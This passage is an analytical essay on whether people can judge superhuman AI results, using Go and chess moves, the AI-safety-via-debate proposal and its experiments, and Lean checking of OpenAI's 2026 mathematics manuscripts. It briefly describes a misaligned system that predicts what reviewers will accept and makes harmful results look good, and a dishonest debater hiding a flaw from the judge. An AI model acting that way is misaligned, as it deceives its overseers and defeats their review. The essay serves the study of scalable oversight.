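One commenter on the Arbital article argues that a superintelligence would have to be efficient at everything. It would correct any bias it detected, and it would predict its own errors better than people could, so people could never predict an error that it had missed. KataGo plays Go far better than the people who exploit it, but they are better at predicting when its evaluation will be wrong. The argument may hold for some future system, but great skill at a task doesn't guarantee that a system can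 predict its own errors.

Yudkowsky maintained that his argument applied unchanged to chess, because chess programs had been superhuman and free of such flaws for years. Arbital's article is more cautious. It says an apparent mistake by a modern chess program need not be a clever move, and calls such a program efficient only relative to ordinary players, who will never see it make a move they can understand as a mistake. Even this is slightly too strong, because an ordinary player could understand Leela's rook blunder once someone had pointed it out, though nobody could have predicted it.

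The argument therefore supports letting a strong program choose the move. If only one in five of an expert's objections is right, replacing the program's move after every objection will usually make its play worse. But the objections can still be worth investigating. Suppose an investigation costs $1 and an undetected error costs $100. Five investigations would then cost $5 and, on average, prevent one $100 loss.

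### Judging results instead of moves

A reviewer may not need to judge individual moves. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes Go as having deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, for a win or a loss. Anyone who can count the score can see that AlphaGo won, even without understanding move 37.

Yudkowsky's main example can be used against his argument. He imagines someone in the 11th century who sees a diagram of an air conditioner and dismisses it as stupid because they don't know the physics that makes it work. But that person could switch the machine on and feel the cold air.

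However, users couldn't learn everything the machine did by feeling the cold air. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as coolants around 1930, and chemists first warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. The harm went unnoticed for more than 40 years, even though users could check that the machines cooled well.

Delay matters more when a system makes many decisions. If an AI makes 50 decisions a day and the consequences take 200 days to appear, it will have made 10,000 decisions before anyone sees the result of the first. Go players learn the result within hours, and they can start another game after a loss.

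Even in Go, people could misjudge who was winning until the game ended. A LessWrong user recalled from the broadcast that Redmond thought Lee was winning game one until near the end, and was surprised when Lee resigned. The result showed Redmond was wrong, but too late for Lee to change how he played.

People can also disagree about whether an AI's plan succeeded even when they agree on its effects. Two economists can agree on what an AI's tax plan did to incomes and prices but disagree about whether those changes were good. There is no final score to settle the question, as there is in Go, and reviewers who dislike the result may be reacting to a bad policy or just an unfamiliar one.

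Another reply is that the experts quickly came to understand the moves, as Fan did with move 37 and the grandmasters often did with AlphaZero's puzzles. People can evidently learn a good deal from a strange result after it appears.

But experts can come to admire a move without checking that it was good. *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016) reported on the day of game two that AlphaGo's suspected errors had turned out to give it an advantage. Nobody could yet have checked this with a stronger program, and KataGo's later analysis of move 37 didn't support it. Professionals were just as quick to praise Lee's move 78, which turned out to have a good reply. A reviewer who approves a strange proposal after hearing a good explanation could be making the same mistake.

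A disaster is also easier to recognise than a move that loses half a point, and a reviewer concerned with safety mainly needs to recognise disasters. This is probably the best reply. The ring-shaped groups partly support it, since amateurs can see the danger that KataGo misses, though only if they look at the right part of the board in time.

Games played by a single honest program can't test the most worrying case, in which a system makes a harmful result look good. Yudkowsky noted that AlphaGo probably had no model of human beings, so if it was further ahead than it appeared, it wasn't hiding its lead. A system that pursues the wrong goal and can predict what its reviewers will accept might avoid producing anything obviously bad, and the reviewers would then need help to see what was wrong.

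### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed one way to help people judge AI answers in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs give competing answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal relies on the assumptions that each AI has a reason to expose the other's false or misleading claims and that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

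Suppose one AI recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express passport service takes two weeks. The traveller may be unable to compare every possible destination, but can check how long the express service takes.

Board games show why this could work. A novice can't tell who is ahead midway through a Go game, but can count the score if two strong players finish it. With 250 possible moves a turn, there are about 10^24 ways to play the next ten moves. The novice needs to see only one of these sequences, because each player would have played a different move if it had helped.

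In complexity theory terms, a judge with limited time and no debaters can settle questions in the class NP, whose answers are quick to check once someone supplies the evidence. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class and includes working out the winner in many board games of limited length. In the paper's one experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two competing programs chose them.

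Assuming that the debaters are perfect is demanding. Most real questions also don't end in a position that can be scored, as a board game does, so the debate has to end in a claim the judge can evaluate. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could give a long argument containing a flaw that neither side could locate. The honest debater might know the conclusion was false and still be unable to show the judge where the argument failed.

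Later tests of debate used language models as the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when both had the same information.

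Debate has worked better when the judge lacks facts than when the judge lacks skill. Move 37 is closer to the case where the judge lacks skill, since Redmond could see every stone that AlphaGo could. Both tests also used models much weaker than those of 2026, so they don't show how well a human would judge a debate between two of today's systems.

### Mathematics as the present test

Mathematicians now have many strange AI results to review. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems.

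Other experts normally decide whether a proof is right. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of ten research-level problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without them. For many of the new results, OpenAI instead supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and the software accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Neither the elegance of the argument nor an expert's sense that it looks wrong affects whether the software accepts it.

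Lean can check a proof roughly as conclusively as a tablebase evaluates a chess position, but somebody has to supply the proof, and a failed proof doesn't show that the theorem is false. The checking can also be quick by human standards. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours.

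Only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, and errors soon turned up among the rest. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that experts detected the error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be correct or repairable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

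### What Lean leaves to people

People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted. For example, Lean's standard subtraction on the natural numbers gives 0 for 3 − 5, because those numbers don't include −2. Lean will therefore accept a valid proof that a − b is never negative, which a reader would misread as a false claim about ordinary subtraction.

The argument in the paper may also differ from the one that Lean checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate a deliberately faulty proof into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but the proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of the correct value, 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only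 that the Lean proof had passed might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. One step in the paper bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives, and the paper claims that bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the input are enough. The closest statement in the Lean code requires m + 5. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who borrows the step from the paper would be relying on a version that Lean hasn't checked.

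Lean also cannot check whether a result is new or important. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed, so the announcement was wrong even if every proof was correct.

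Importance takes longer to judge. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the 722 manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one was formally verified. But according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a human who proved the collection's result related to the Riemann hypothesis would instantly win a Fields Medal. Readers would therefore learn little about the best manuscripts from an average opinion of all 722.

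Mathematics is unusually well suited to human review. A theorem has a precise statement, a machine can check the proof, and OpenAI could withdraw a faulty manuscript before it did much damage. An AI's plan for running a hospital has no precise definition of success, and a sign error in it could harm patients before anyone corrected it.

Even in mathematics, some cases still depend on expert opinion. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it, so outsiders can't yet check the proof or the committee's judgement.

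Experts also decide which of the published manuscripts get read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI rubbish and told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Redmond had doubted move 37 for much the same reason. A Lean proof could show whether Bauerschmidt would have deleted a correct result, but more than half of the main results did not have one.
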